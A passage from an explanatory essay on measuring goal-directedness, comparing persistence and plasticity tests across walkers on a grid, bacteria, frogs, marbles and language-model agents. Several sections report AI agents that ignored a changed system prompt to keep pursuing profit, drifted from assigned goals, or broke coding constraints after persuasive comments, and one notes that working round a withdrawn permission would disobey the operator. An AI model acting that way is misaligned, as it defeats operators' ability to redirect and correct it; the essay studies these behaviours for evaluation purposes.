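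A harder version had the agents pursue profit temporarily, as a means to reducing emissions later, and then switch. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, though some runs had more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) of profit-seeking before it. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. All the models were worse at selling the stocks they already held than at buying the right new ones.

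Arike and colleagues investigated why longer profit-seeking phases led to more drift. Replacing the phase with an equally long block of one repeated token caused much less drift, so length alone did not explain the effect. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of such replies. This suggests the agents were partly copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant.

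If the explanation is right, it also casts doubt on some of the good scores. An agent that has bought low-emission stocks for 20 quarters can resist pressure by doing the same again, so it would look persistent for the same reason that the replayer does on its recorded route. We can only tell whether it is pursuing a goal or repeating itself in a situation where the goal requires it to break with its past behaviour.

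Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) created such a situation with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*. They also made the drift score depend on what the agent holds at the time, so an agent that lapses and recovers can return to zero. Under the original kind of pressure, all the models except GPT-4o mini showed practically no drift over 30 quarters. The researchers then tried something much closer to a push: they gave each model the history and portfolio of a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted, and let it continue for ten quarters. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further.

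The researchers also had the models take over from a GPT-4o mini run that had failed to switch from an emissions goal to a profit goal. After the longer version of this run, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters. Most of the others put each quarter's new money into profitable stocks but kept the low-emission stocks they had inherited, so, like the replayer pushed to (8,0), they made good moves without reaching the goal.

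These results depend on the setting, as Lee and McShea would expect. Most of the models recovered well from an inherited history when the task was to order a queue of emergency patients. The prompt's wording also mattered, since GPT-5 mini recovered fully in the trading simulation only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held. What looks like weak persistence may therefore partly be uncertainty about what the goal requires. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may score differently.

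### Outcome or instruction?

A low drift score can mean that an agent keeps returning to an outcome or merely that it follows its instructions. Menon and colleagues tested a case where the two conflict. A model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers edited its system prompt to ask for low emissions instead. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on pursuing profit. They failed to follow their new instructions, but this could count as successful persistence towards an outcome, unless they were only repeating their earlier trades. High persistence is not always desirable, since people may need to change a system's goal.

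*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) measured adherence more directly. Agents had to complete 12 programming tasks while obeying a constraint, such as favouring speed over repeated security checks. Comments in the code argued against the constraint. GPT-5 mini violated the speed rule in every run by the ninth task, but was much less easily persuaded to break a rule that favoured security. The score records whether each piece of code complies, and there is no final state for the agent to approach. The violations could even indicate persistence towards a different outcome, secure software, which the model's training may have encouraged.

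By contrast, *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures an outcome. Agents must find a set number of items in a software repository or finish a set number of small data jobs, and a separate program counts the valid results, regardless of whether the agent claims to have finished. Two commercial coding agents, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, completed many of the tasks that required 50 items, but only three out of nine in each condition when the target was 100. In simpler agents, adding software that recorded past searches and submissions raised success to between 69 and 78 per cent, so many of the failures probably came from losing track of earlier work.

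This is persistence in the everyday sense of carrying on, because nothing pushes the agent back. A tester could push it back by cancelling 20 accepted items halfway through, then check whether the agent replaces them. A similar test in the trading simulation could raise a company's emissions sharply after the agent has bought its shares. An agent pursuing low emissions should then sell the shares, while one copying its earlier purchases would probably buy more.

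*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a scale of "temporal commitment", from T0 to T4, as part of FIT-Eval, a protocol for judging how far an AI system behaves as if it had intentions. A system at T0 abandons tasks immediately, one at T1 keeps going for two or three steps, and one at T2 reliably completes tasks of medium length. At T3 it maintains long-term plans under mild disturbance, and at T4 it withstands hostile or very noisy conditions. Evaluators interrupt long tasks and check whether the system keeps its overall objective while adapting the individual steps. Doing so is closer to persistence towards an outcome than to obedience, although the user may still have specified the objective.

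The scale has drawbacks as a measure of persistence. It combines the length of the task with the severity of the disturbance, so it's unclear how to score a system that recovers from severe disturbances but only in short tasks. It also doesn't correct for chance or require disturbances that are new to the system. FIT-Eval averages the T score with four others, one of which also rewards keeping a goal through disturbances, so the overall result partly counts persistence twice. Chiappetta and Mahari present the protocol as a proposal that still needs validation. For now, a tester could use the levels to plan disturbances of increasing severity, and report P and the rate of arrival at each level.

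## Changing the start and blocking the route: how to measure plasticity

A system can recover from every push and still have only one way of reaching its goal. To test whether it has others, an experimenter can change where it starts or block its usual means. A system can have plasticity of starts without plasticity of means, or the reverse. A train can get to the terminus from any station on its line, but it has no other route if a tree falls across the track. Someone who knows six ways to walk home from the office can avoid a blocked street, but may get lost if they start from the next town.

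### Variety of circumstances

In the early 1950s, R. B. Braithwaite and Gerd Sommerhoff each tried to define goal-directedness by this kind of flexibility. Lee and McShea class both accounts as behavioural, unlike accounts based on a mechanism such as feedback.

In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), Braithwaite characterised goal-directed behaviour by the organism's ability to reach the same goal in a variety of circumstances, often by different activities. He used "variancy" for the set of circumstances in which a system would reach its goal. A system with a larger variancy is more plastic.

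On the walkers' grid, a circumstance is a starting square together with any obstacles. With no obstacles, the replayer reaches (0,0) from ten squares, (1,0) to (10,0), because it goes west from all of them and a run ends when the walker reaches the goal. Its variancy has ten members, although it does the same thing in every one. Counting circumstances can therefore overstate a system's flexibility.

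Sommerhoff's definition, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), avoids this by requiring the system's response to vary with its circumstances. He called the relation "directive correlation". It involves an earlier condition C, the circumstances E and the response R that follow from it, and the goal G, which comes later still. R is directively correlated with E, with respect to G, if there is a set of possible values of C for which two things hold:

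1. Changing C from one value to another changes both E and R.
2. Each value of C produces a pair of E and R that leads to G, but the E from one value combined with the R from another does not.

If C can take the values C₁, C₂ and so on, then Eᵢ and Rⱼ together lead to G only when i = j.

An anti-aircraft gun that tracks its target shows directive correlation. The aircraft's course during tracking (C) affects both where the aircraft is when the gun fires (E) and where the gun points (R), and G is a hit. The aim that hits an aircraft coming from the north would miss one coming from the east. A gun bolted in one position might hit an aircraft that happened to cross its line of fire, but there would be no directive correlation because its aim would not change with the aircraft's course. The cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby later rewrote the definition in set theory, according to the entry for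 *directive correlation* in the index to his notebooks.

The definition suggests a check that is easy to run on software. A tester can record the maximizer's moves from (6,4), six west and four south in some order, and play them back from (4,6). They end at (−2,2), so they suited only the start the maximizer chose them for. The replayer makes the same moves from every start, and so does the state copier on the recorded squares. To find out whether a system's response depends on its circumstances, a tester has to include starts where the right move for one would be wrong for another.

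Sommerhoff's definition is less suited to plasticity of means. Taken strictly, it allows only one successful response to each circumstance, but there are 210 equally short routes from (6,4). A tester can treat all these routes as one response, though that doesn't show what the system would do if one of them failed.

### Filings, lovers and frogs

William James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1918, first published in 1890) gives the classic example of plasticity of means. Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and never go round it. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he soon climbs it or finds some other way to reach her. Romeo can vary his path to reach a fixed end, whereas the filings follow a fixed path and arrive only if nothing blocks it.

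James makes the same contrast with air bubbles and a frog. Bubbles rising through a pail of water collect under an upturned jar and stay there. A frog in the same position explores until it swims down and out under the rim. To reach the air, it first has to move away from the surface, so its escape would lower a persistence score that counted only upward moves.

Nineteenth-century physiologists also tried removing the animal's usual means of reaching the goal. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the experimenter has amputated that foot, the stump moves uselessly at first, but after a pause many frogs wipe the spot with the left foot. Pflüger and Lewes, whom James cites, concluded that the right leg had moved for a purpose from the start. They argued that if the acid merely triggered a fixed movement, the frog would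 keep moving the stump and never switch to the other leg.

A simpler possible explanation is that the frog's spinal cord contains two reflexes, one that moves the right foot and another that moves the left foot if the irritation continues. Removing one foot cannot distinguish this fixed fallback from a search for other means. A better test would also block the second means, or use an obstacle the system is unlikely to have met before. Friedrich Goltz came close to such a test when he sewed up one leg of a brainless frog and laid it on its back. The frog still turned over, though it needed very different movements from the usual ones.

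A tester also needs to record how the system succeeds. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* makes this point about the Skinner box, a cage in which an automatic counter records each time an animal presses a lever, but not which paw it uses. Powers (1989), in *Living Control Systems*, regards such variation as essential, because animals can only keep producing the same result, such as a web or a dam, by adjusting their actions to each disturbance. Psychologists often attribute the variation to statistical noise instead. A tester of an AI agent would likewise log its commands as well as its successes.

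### A formula for starts

Lee and McShea's measure of plasticity deals with starts. They plot the length of each path to the goal against the distance at which it began. For a perfect system the two are equal, so the points lie on a line with a slope of 1. A less direct system needs more than one extra unit of path for each extra unit of distance, which makes the slope steeper. If S is the slope, plasticity is:

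Q = 1/S

To find S, they group runs with similar starting distances, take the median path length in each group and fit a straight line to the medians. They use the median because a path can't be shorter than the starting distance but has no upper limit, so a few very long paths could distort the mean. They compare the result with a perfect system rather than a random one because the lengths of random walks vary too much to show a stable relationship with starting distance.

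How the tester fits the line can change the result considerably. Suppose a system always wastes ten steps before setting off, so that it takes 15 steps from a distance of 5 and 20 from a distance of 10. A line through these two points has a slope of 1, which gives a perfect Q of 1. Lee and McShea's written procedure calls for a line through the origin, and the best-fitting one has a slope of 2.2, which gives a Q of only 0.45.

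The analysis of the bacteria used an arbitrary finishing line across the channel and included only the tracks that reached it. The slope was 1.401, so Q was 0.714. With the finishing line further up the gradient, the slope was 1.994 and Q was 0.502. For the person looking for the heat source, the slope was 5.673 and Q was 0.176 (the paper's discussion section gives 0.181).

Lee and McShea rule out comparing the bacterium's plasticity with the person's because goal-directedness depends on both the organism and its environment, and here both were different. We therefore can't conclude that the bacterium is more plastic. They point out that a person immersed in the bacterium's channel would be concerned about drowning, not food. They think it would be meaningful to compare two related species of migrating bird, or successive generations of a floor-sweeping robot. AI systems are easier to compare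 than organisms in this respect, since a tester can give them identical environments and starting points.

Differences in method also affected the scores. The person could move only along the grid lines, but the starting distances were measured in straight lines. If the source was three squares across and four up, the distance was recorded as 5 squares, but even a perfect searcher would have needed seven steps. Correcting for this would raise the person's score, though probably not above 0.25. The bacteria's scores are probably too high. A bacterium on a long, winding path was more likely to drop out of the recording before reaching the finishing line, especially if it started far away, and losing such paths makes the slope shallower. Lee and McShea see no reason to expect a systematic bias from this, but the size of the gap between the bacteria's two kinds of score suggests there was one.

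Q measures how efficiently a system reaches its goal from different distances. It does not measure plasticity of means, because a system with exactly one route from each start can get the maximum score. It also does not always separate imitators from maximizers. If the state copier starts from (2,0), (4,0), (6,0), (8,0) and (10,0), its path is as long as the starting distance every time, so Q is 1. The replayer and the maximizer also score 1 from these squares.

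Adding starts away from the recorded route helps only if the tester counts the failures. From (5,−5), the state copier reaches the goal within ten moves in about one of every 250 runs, always by a shortest route. A tester who discarded the failed runs would again get Q = 1. Reporting the arrival rate alongside Q would show how often the system fails.

Outside a grid, the tester needs a substitute for distance. For the software-repair agents, distance could be the number of edits in the shortest known repair, and path length could be the number of edits the agent makes. The tester could then plant faults of various sizes in parts of the program that the training records don't cover.

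### Blocking the usual means

To test plasticity of means, a tester can block the usual route, take away a tool, or make the goal depend on a new intermediate step.

Suppose the tester closes square (5,0) on the grid, so a walker that tries to enter it stays where it is. All walkers start at (10,0).

| Walker | Result |
|---|---|
| Random walker | Gets round the block and arrives eventually |
| Replayer | Reaches (6,0) in four moves, spends the other six against the block and halts |
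| State copier | Reaches (6,0) and tries to go west for ever |
| Rule copier | Goes round the block if the demonstrator would have done so |
| Maximizer, with the block on its map | Arrives in 12 moves |
| Maximizer, with a map that never changes | Reaches (6,0) and tries to go west for ever |

The state copier behaves just like the filings. It does worse than the random walker because its record covers (6,0), so it never makes the random move that might free it. The rule copier's result depends on its demonstrator. If the demonstrator would have gone around the obstacle, this test cannot distinguish the rule copier from the maximizer.

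In the last row, a maximizer with an out-of-date map keeps planning a route through (5,0) and gets stuck in the same place as the state copier, even though it still chooses the move that looks best. Before concluding that a system lacks plasticity of means, the tester should check that the system can detect the block. If the maximizer learned of the block by walking into it, it would arrive in 13 moves, including the failed one.

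With a block in place, a perfect system would also score less than 1 for both persistence and Q. The 12-move route includes one step away from the row, which takes the walker further from (0,0) if distance is measured as though the block weren't there. Lee and McShea leave correcting Q for obstacles to later work. The simplest solution is to redefine distance as the length of the shortest open route. From (10,0) that distance is 12, and every move of the detour reduces it by one.

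For an AI agent, removing a tool is often easier than blocking a route. The company with the repair agents could disable their usual editor and see whether they change the files from the command line instead. It should make clear that the editor is broken and not forbidden, because working around either obstacle shows plasticity of means, but working around a withdrawn permission may also be disobeying the operator. If an agent stops, the company needs to know whether it found no other method or took the missing editor as a sign that it should not continue.

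Requiring a new intermediate step can make the test more demanding, since the system may first have to do something that takes it further from the goal. The test needs a control in which the step is unnecessary. Otherwise the tester can't tell whether the system takes the step because the goal requires it or out of habit.

### A language model with a key and a door

Arghal, Chen and colleagues ran both versions in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model that anyone can download and run. The model saw each grid in full, as text, and chose one move at a time. It was told to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. In the main experiment, the grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like, and a run failed if it exceeded one and a half times the length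 of the shortest route. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3 per cent on the smallest grids to 78.7 per cent on the largest, and from 100 per cent on open grids to 66.6 per cent on the most maze-like.

To vary the starts without changing the difficulty, the researchers reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, transposed it, or swapped the start and the goal. Across 300 pairs of original and altered grids, none of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the success rate or the share of optimal moves. For the success rate, the p-value was 0.311 under rotation and 0.582 under reflection. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the change had no effect, and values below 0.05 usually count as significant.) The estimated effects were also small.

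This is good evidence that the model could handle varied starts, but weaker evidence that it had no directional bias. Because the original grids were already random, a model biased towards moving right might do better on some rotated grids and worse on others, leaving the average unchanged. A more sensitive test would rotate each route back and compare it with the model's route on the original grid.

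In the intermediate-step test, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, so the model first had to fetch a key. It succeeded in all 100 runs, and 98.7 per cent of its moves were optimal. However, the prompt included an explanation of how keys and doors worked and an instruction to pick up the key first. The result therefore shows that the model could fit a required step into a route. To test whether it could discover the step for itself, the researchers would have had to leave these out and let the model find out what the key did.

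The control was the grid with a useless key and no door. The fall in key pickups from 100 to 17 per cent of runs suggests that the model usually fetched the key because the door required it. But the useless key still affected the model's route, since 75 per cent of the non-optimal moves went towards it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the model was partly imitating its training data, though it otherwise adapted its route to the goal.

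They also built a grid with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs, compared with about half if it had no preference between the routes, but it might have favoured that route even without the key. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs with the key present and 75.5 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

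### What the internal states added

Arghal and colleagues then tested whether some of the model's mistakes came from a wrong internal picture of the grid. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict what is on each square from the numbers the model computes internally. The better of their two kinds of probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, even on the largest grids, but it was less accurate about walls.

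The researchers treated the decoded grid as the model's map and calculated the optimal moves on it. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on this map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were optimal on the decoded map. This suggests that when the model made a mistake, it was often heading for the goal with a faulty map, much like the maximizer stuck at (6,0).

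The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. About 87 per cent of the moves were optimal on the real grid, so the real grid predicted the model's behaviour better than its supposed map did. Some mistakes would match the decoded map by chance, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good. Allowing several candidate positions for the agent and the goal improved the fit, but this happens automatically because more moves then count as optimal.

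Another probe tried to predict the next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model had reasoned about its move and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. For sequences of five or more moves, the probe was more accurate when it used the internal states from before the reasoning. From those states, it predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Guessing is a weak baseline here, because routes often continue in the same direction for several squares. Still, the results suggest that the model had some information about its route beyond the next step, and that reasoning shifted the emphasis to the immediate move.

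A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To check for this, the researchers took internal states from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else and inserted them into the current run. Changing one layer at a time never altered the move in 456 attempts, while changing all the layers at once always did. The information that determines the move therefore seems to be spread over many layers, and the experiment did not establish that the states the probes read affect behaviour.

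All these results come from one fairly small model, set to a low level of reasoning, on grids it could see in full. Arghal and colleagues also tried hiding most of the grid until the agent came near. This is closer to Romeo's situation, because an obstacle may come as a surprise. GPT-OSS-20B backtracked needlessly, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model from late 2025, made the same mistakes, except that it didn't walk into walls. The researchers left these trials out of the main study because they couldn't tell whether the mistakes came from a lack of ability or a lack of goal-directedness. Newer models may well do better.

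### Why one score is not enough

Lee and McShea argue that persistence and plasticity are partly independent. Zigzagging in tiny steps gives high persistence but low plasticity. For the reverse, they imagine a person who mostly drifts in small random movements but occasionally makes a long dash straight for the goal. Her persistence is low because few of her moves are good, but her plasticity is high because her path is still quite short. Their measurements seem to fit this pattern, with the bacterium scoring low on persistence and high on plasticity, and the person they measured scoring high on persistence and low on plasticity.

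These measurements are weaker evidence than they appear. On a line, if all moves are the same length, persistence over a completed run equals the starting distance divided by the path length. For example, a walker that starts 10 squares away and takes 20 moves must make 15 good moves and 5 bad ones. Its persistence is (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5, which equals 10/20. Lee and McShea treated the bacteria as moving on a line, so the two scores should be similar, but persistence was about 0.04 and plasticity was 0.714 or 0.502. The bacteria's moves varied in length, but a more important reason for the gap is probably that the persistence score included bacteria that never reached the finishing line, while the plasticity score left them out. The difference was modest for the person, with a persistence of about 0.31, calculated by pooling the published counts of moves, and a plasticity of 0.176.

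In the grid, the replayer that the tester pushed to (5,−5) had a persistence of 1, but it halted before reaching the goal, so it has no completed path from which to calculate Q.

A system's plasticity of starts and plasticity of means can differ just as much. For example, a walker that always tries to reduce whichever coordinate is further from zero takes a shortest route from every square on the open grid, so it scores 1 for both persistence and Q. But if the tester closes (5,0) and starts the walker at (10,0), it gets permanently stuck at (6,0).

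An average would hide this. If the tester ran several such blocks and the walker failed them all, its scores for persistence, starts and means would be 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.67. A system that scored 0.67 on each would have the same average but would get past two blocks out of three. Anyone relying on a block to contain the system needs to see the score for means on its own.

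## Ruling out marbles, pendulums and other settling systems

A marble in a bowl passes the tests for persistence and plasticity of starts, because it returns to the bottom after a push and ends up there wherever it starts. In a bowl of syrup, it creeps straight down without overshooting. Every move brings it closer to the bottom and its path is as short as possible, so its persistence and Q are both 1, well above the bacteria's scores.

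In an empty bowl, the marble rolls past the bottom and up the other side. Without friction it would do so forever, spending half its time approaching the bottom and half moving away from it. That is no better than chance, so its persistence would be 0. Adding syrup raises the marble's persistence by damping this motion, but is very unlikely to give it a goal.

The marble is an equilibrium system in the sense that it settles into a single state by physical law alone. Bedau uses the term more widely, for anything that tends towards a steady state, including the kidneys and muscles that regulate water in the blood. He wants a condition that counts the kidneys as goal-directed but not the marble. Nagel admitted that his two signs of goal-directedness fit "well nigh all processes in which some equilibrium state is restored", and he thought a concept this broad would be useless. Whether a system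 has a goal also doesn't depend on whether people care where it settles. There are presumably undiscovered species whose goals interest nobody, and caring about a marble doesn't give it a goal.

### Nagel's independence condition

Nagel's solution was to require that the variables governing a goal-directed system be independent, meaning that, within limits, the value of one at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others. He did not make clear which variables he meant, so Bedau works through the possibilities.

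On the simplest reading, at least two independent variables must govern the system. This excludes an ideal pendulum, but not one that hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with temperature, since temperature and gravity vary independently. It also doesn't exclude a pendulum under a balloon, where air pressure determines the altitude, which slightly changes the pull of gravity. Most real pendulums have some complication of this kind.

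Requiring the independent variables to be ones that bring the system back would rule out some pendulums, but not all. It would exclude the rubber-band and balloon pendulums, where only gravity returns the bob, and still include the kidneys and muscles, which each help to correct the blood. But it would also include a steel bob swinging above a magnet, which has two independent restoring forces, and adding a magnet doesn't give a pendulum a goal. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated as well would exclude the magnetic pendulum, but it would also exclude the kidneys and muscles, because each responds to the water in the blood and not to the other.

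Nagel may instead have meant that the disturbing forces must be independent of the restoring ones. This would exclude a pendulum, because the size of the displacement determines the size of the restoring force. But it would also exclude a healthy mammal, whose kidneys remove more water the more it drinks. Persistence consists of matching the correction to the disturbance, so this reading rules out most of the systems that Nagel wanted to count as goal-directed.

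He later made an exception for matching that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine spins a pair of weighted arms, which spread as it speeds up and reduce the flow of steam. If someone unhitches the governor, the arms can have any spread at any engine speed, so the linkage matched them, not a law of nature. Bedau replies that the marble passes this test too, because if someone shatters the bowl, pushing the marble no longer produces a matching return. The matching therefore depended on the structure of the bowl.

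Bedau's reply defeats the condition as Nagel stated it, but a tester can still distinguish the governor from the marble in a bowl by checking whether the system can be given a false reading. The governor has one part that registers the engine's speed and another that corrects it, so holding the arms apart by hand would slow an engine that was already running at the right speed. The bowl has no separate part that registers where the marble is, so there is no reading to falsify.

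Finally, Bedau considers the philosopher Robert Van Gulick's suggestion that the causal connection between disturbance and correction must not be simple and direct. He replies by describing a pendulum that still has no goal, even though the causes involved are very indirect. Its steel bob hangs on a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, and the length of the band depends on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge.

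These examples make a good case against counting variables or causal steps. They don't prove that every condition on a system's structure must fail, and Bedau leaves his general argument for that claim to another paper. The examples also assume that pendulums have no goals at all, which some later writers reject.

### Whether the goal is good for anything

Bedau himself argues that the marble has no goal because its return to the bottom is of no value to anything. He imagines a creature with a marble and bowl inside it as an organ of balance, and people who use a marble and bowl to measure whether a surface is stable. In both cases the marble moves exactly as before, but its movement now serves a goal because it benefits someone. Being part of something complicated would not be enough, since a solar system with many planets and moons could contain a simple equilibrium system without either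 having a goal.

Bedau calls something "good for" a thing if it promotes that thing's own interests, regardless of what anyone else thinks. Water is good for a plant in this sense. A vortex in a draining bath also needs water to continue, but it has no interests, so water isn't good for it.

This condition is hard to test. The marble in the organ rolls like any other marble, so pushing or blocking a marble couldn't reveal whether it is the one from the organ. A tester could remove the organ and see whether the creature falls over, but that shows only that the organ has an effect. Cutting off the water ends the vortex and kills the plant, and we need a theory of interests to say that only the plant is worse off. Bedau acknowledges that he doesn't supply one.

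The value condition is also a poor guide to AI systems. The company's two repair agents both benefit the company while they fix its software, so the condition does not distinguish them. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin to the end of the level benefited nobody. Bedau allows in a note that it may be enough if an appropriate person believed a system was valuable or intended it to be, but nobody intended the agents to ignore the coin. Unless they had interests of their own, perhaps through maintaining themselves, he would have to deny that they had the goal of going right. AI safety researchers particularly want to detect systems that competently pursue something nobody wanted, and the condition would exclude many of these systems.

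### Accepting the marble as slightly goal-directed

Another response is to count the marble as goal-directed but give it a low score. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system in nearly Nagel's terms. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite disturbances. Flint accepts that a ball in a valley meets this definition, but only as a weak case. The ball recovers from changes to its position and speed, but it would stop rolling if someone turned it into a cube.

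Nagel's worry that such a concept would cover nearly everything is exaggerated. If someone moves one of the balls rolling around a billiard table, the balls will probably come to rest in a different arrangement. A nudged satellite stays in its new orbit. A bottle cap keeps water in but doesn't bring back water that is already outside.

Flint measures robustness by how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be. A tester can check this directly but has to decide what counts as a disturbance. The marble also returns after someone paints it or plays music near it, and counting these would inflate its score. Tugby defines a disturbance as something that would prevent the outcome if the system did not compensate for it, which excludes the paint and the music.

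Flint gives a software counterpart of the marble. A short program finds the square root of 2 by starting from a guess x and repeatedly moving it down the slope of (x² − 2)², a curve with its low points at the square roots of 2. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it can still converge on the right answer. Trying varied starts is a good way to find where a basin ends, and here it shows that the essay's code doesn't reach the right answer from every number the computer can represent, although Flint says it does. From −1 it settles on the negative root, from 0 it stops immediately because the curve is flat there, and from 100 its guesses swing further and further from the answer.

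Flint also asks whether a tiny change could give the system a new target. Changing a few memory cells could make a robot carry a vase to a different place, but no such change would send the ball elsewhere. Flint rates a tree as intermediate, because changing the shape of its leaves would mean editing the genes in all its cells. The test is easy to run on software, where replacing the 2 with a 3 makes the program find a different root. However, it only shows how easily someone can redirect a system, so it doesn't establish whether the system has a goal.

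McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, accept the marble as goal-directed for a different reason. According to their field theory, a goal-directed thing is directed by a field, a larger physical structure that surrounds it. The marble's field is gravity, the torpedo's is the sound of a ship, and the bacterium's is a chemical gradient. The field is present wherever the thing starts or strays, which explains both plasticity and persistence. A watch that receives a signal from a phone corrects itself when it runs slow, while an old mechanical watch stays slow.

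A system guided by a field must have some freedom to go astray. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, compare a ball in a funnel with a ball in a tube barely wider than the ball. The first ball still reaches the bottom after bumps in the funnel deflect it, so they consider it slightly goal-directed. The second has almost no room to deviate, and they conclude that it is no longer goal-directed. They also describe a car without sensors or satellite navigation that stores complete driving instructions from each of a thousand starting points to each of a thousand destinations. Like the replayer, the car only follows stored lists, so it doesn't correct its course if a pothole knocks it sideways, and it gets lost from any other starting point.

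A tester can check for guidance by changing the field, for instance by lighting a sunflower from the other side or tilting a marble's bowl. It is less clear what to change for a software agent. Babcock and McShea count an advertising campaign as a field, so they might also count a prompt that stays in view throughout the task. The concept is so loose that a tester could probably find a field for anything that returned to its course, which would make the theory hard to refute.

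The degree of goal-directedness that field theory assigns cannot be measured from behaviour, either. McShea and Babcock base it on how many levels of structure are nested inside one another and how many such hierarchies work in parallel. The marble has one level. A dung beetle, which uses the Milky Way to keep a straight course, has several, as well as separate systems for avoiding obstacles and regulating its body, and finding these requires looking inside the beetle. The ranking can also contradict the scores for persistence and plasticity, although McShea helped devise both methods. For example, the marble in syrup scores higher than the bacterium on P and Q but has fewer levels.

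### Mistakes and false signals

*Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the common feature of goal-directed activities is that they can go right or wrong. For example, blood should clot when there is an injury and not at other times. Mistakes are possible because organisms respond to markers, signs that usually accompany the thing that matters. The platelets that start a clot detect injuries only indirectly, by responding to a short sequence of amino acids on the protein collagen that injuries reliably expose. A fatty plaque in an artery can present the same sequence, and the platelets may then start a clot that blocks the artery.

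This suggests presenting the sign without the thing it stands for. Hill and colleagues mention experiments in which toads approached rectangles moving parallel to their longest side, as worms do, though no food was present. Holding the governor's arms apart is the same kind of test. The company could make its automatic check report a failure when the software is working, and see whether a repair agent starts changing good code. A careful agent might first investigate whether the report was true, so the tester should also try falsifying whatever the agent consults next.

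The marble seems to have no marker to falsify, but a critic could disagree. If a dent in the side of the bowl catches the marble, the critic could say that the slope is the marble's marker for the bottom and that the marble has mistaken the dent for the bottom. Hill and colleagues' definition of a marker cannot settle this, because it requires the behaviour to be directed at a goal already. Their account explains how a goal-directed system makes mistakes, and they do not offer it as a test for marbles. A narrower test is whether the system responds, as the governor does but the marble does not, to a signal that someone can change without changing the thing it indicates.

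Whether a response is a mistake also depends on what the response is for. Hill and colleagues point out that a variant of the amino acid sequence might start clotting just as well, less well or better, and that a physical description of the variants would not show which is which. The less effective variant might even help a patient whose blood clotted too readily. For organisms, survival often provides a standard. For the CoinRun agents, there are at least two possible goals to judge by. If their goal was the coin, they were wrong to treat the end of the level as a sign of it, but if their goal was to go right, they made no mistake.

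Another check is whether the system learns to ignore a misleading signal. Some harmful bacteria smell like food to the worm *C. elegans*, which approaches them at first but learns to avoid the smell. Hill and colleagues use this case against field theory, because the bacteria and their smell stay the same, so the change in direction must come from the worm's response. A marble doesn't learn to avoid a dent, but a thermostat doesn't learn either, and will turn the heating off every time someone holds a match under it. The thermostat still has a goal on the cybernetic account, so on that account a failure to learn doesn't show that a system has no goal.

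### Controls from the debate about dispositions

Even a well-chosen disturbance can give the wrong result. Tugby compares goals with dispositions such as fragility. We might define a dish as fragile if it would break when struck, and likewise say that a cat has the goal of catching a mouse if it would catch any mouse that appeared. Philosophers have found several kinds of counterexample to the first definition, and Tugby finds similar ones for the second.

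Some disturbances remove the property they are meant to reveal. In an example by the philosopher C. B. Martin, a device cuts the power to a live wire as soon as anything touches it, so touching the wire never produces a current. Similarly, a cat waiting for a mouse might lose interest if its owner offered it salmon just as the mouse came out. Undoing a software agent's work might also restart the agent and erase its instructions. If it then fails to redo the work, the tester has learned little about its earlier goal.

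Sometimes the property remains but something outside the system prevents the result. Uranium above a critical mass is disposed to start a chain reaction, but boron rods can absorb the radiation and stop it. Similarly, a security filter could block every command an agent sends, so the tester's log should include blocked commands.

The opposite problem arises when something other than the agent produces the result. David Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that isn't fragile, but when struck makes a noise that annoys someone nearby so much that he tears it apart. Similarly, the company's software might have a rule that restores the last working version whenever a check fails. Even an agent that did nothing would then appear to repair the damage. Repeating the disturbance with the agent switched off shows whether the repair happens without it.

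This control also rules out the ordinary marble. A marble can't be switched off, but any inert ball of the same size and weight would also return to the bottom. If the chance score includes the effect of gravity on such a ball, R is 1 and persistence is undefined, as it was for the walker in the corner of a bounded grid. A dead bacterium, by contrast, would only drift. The control does not exclude settling systems that need power, such as an electromagnet that pulls a pin back, because the pin stops returning when the current is off.

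Tugby suggests that goal-directedness may be a real power that explains how a system would behave in other circumstances, so a system can have a goal that it never reaches. This doesn't exclude the marble either. Tugby notes that if a power needs only a little plasticity and persistence to count as goal-directed, most or even all powers might qualify. The suggestion also doesn't provide a new test, because a tester can observe only the behaviour that the power is supposed to explain.

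### Which settling systems still get through

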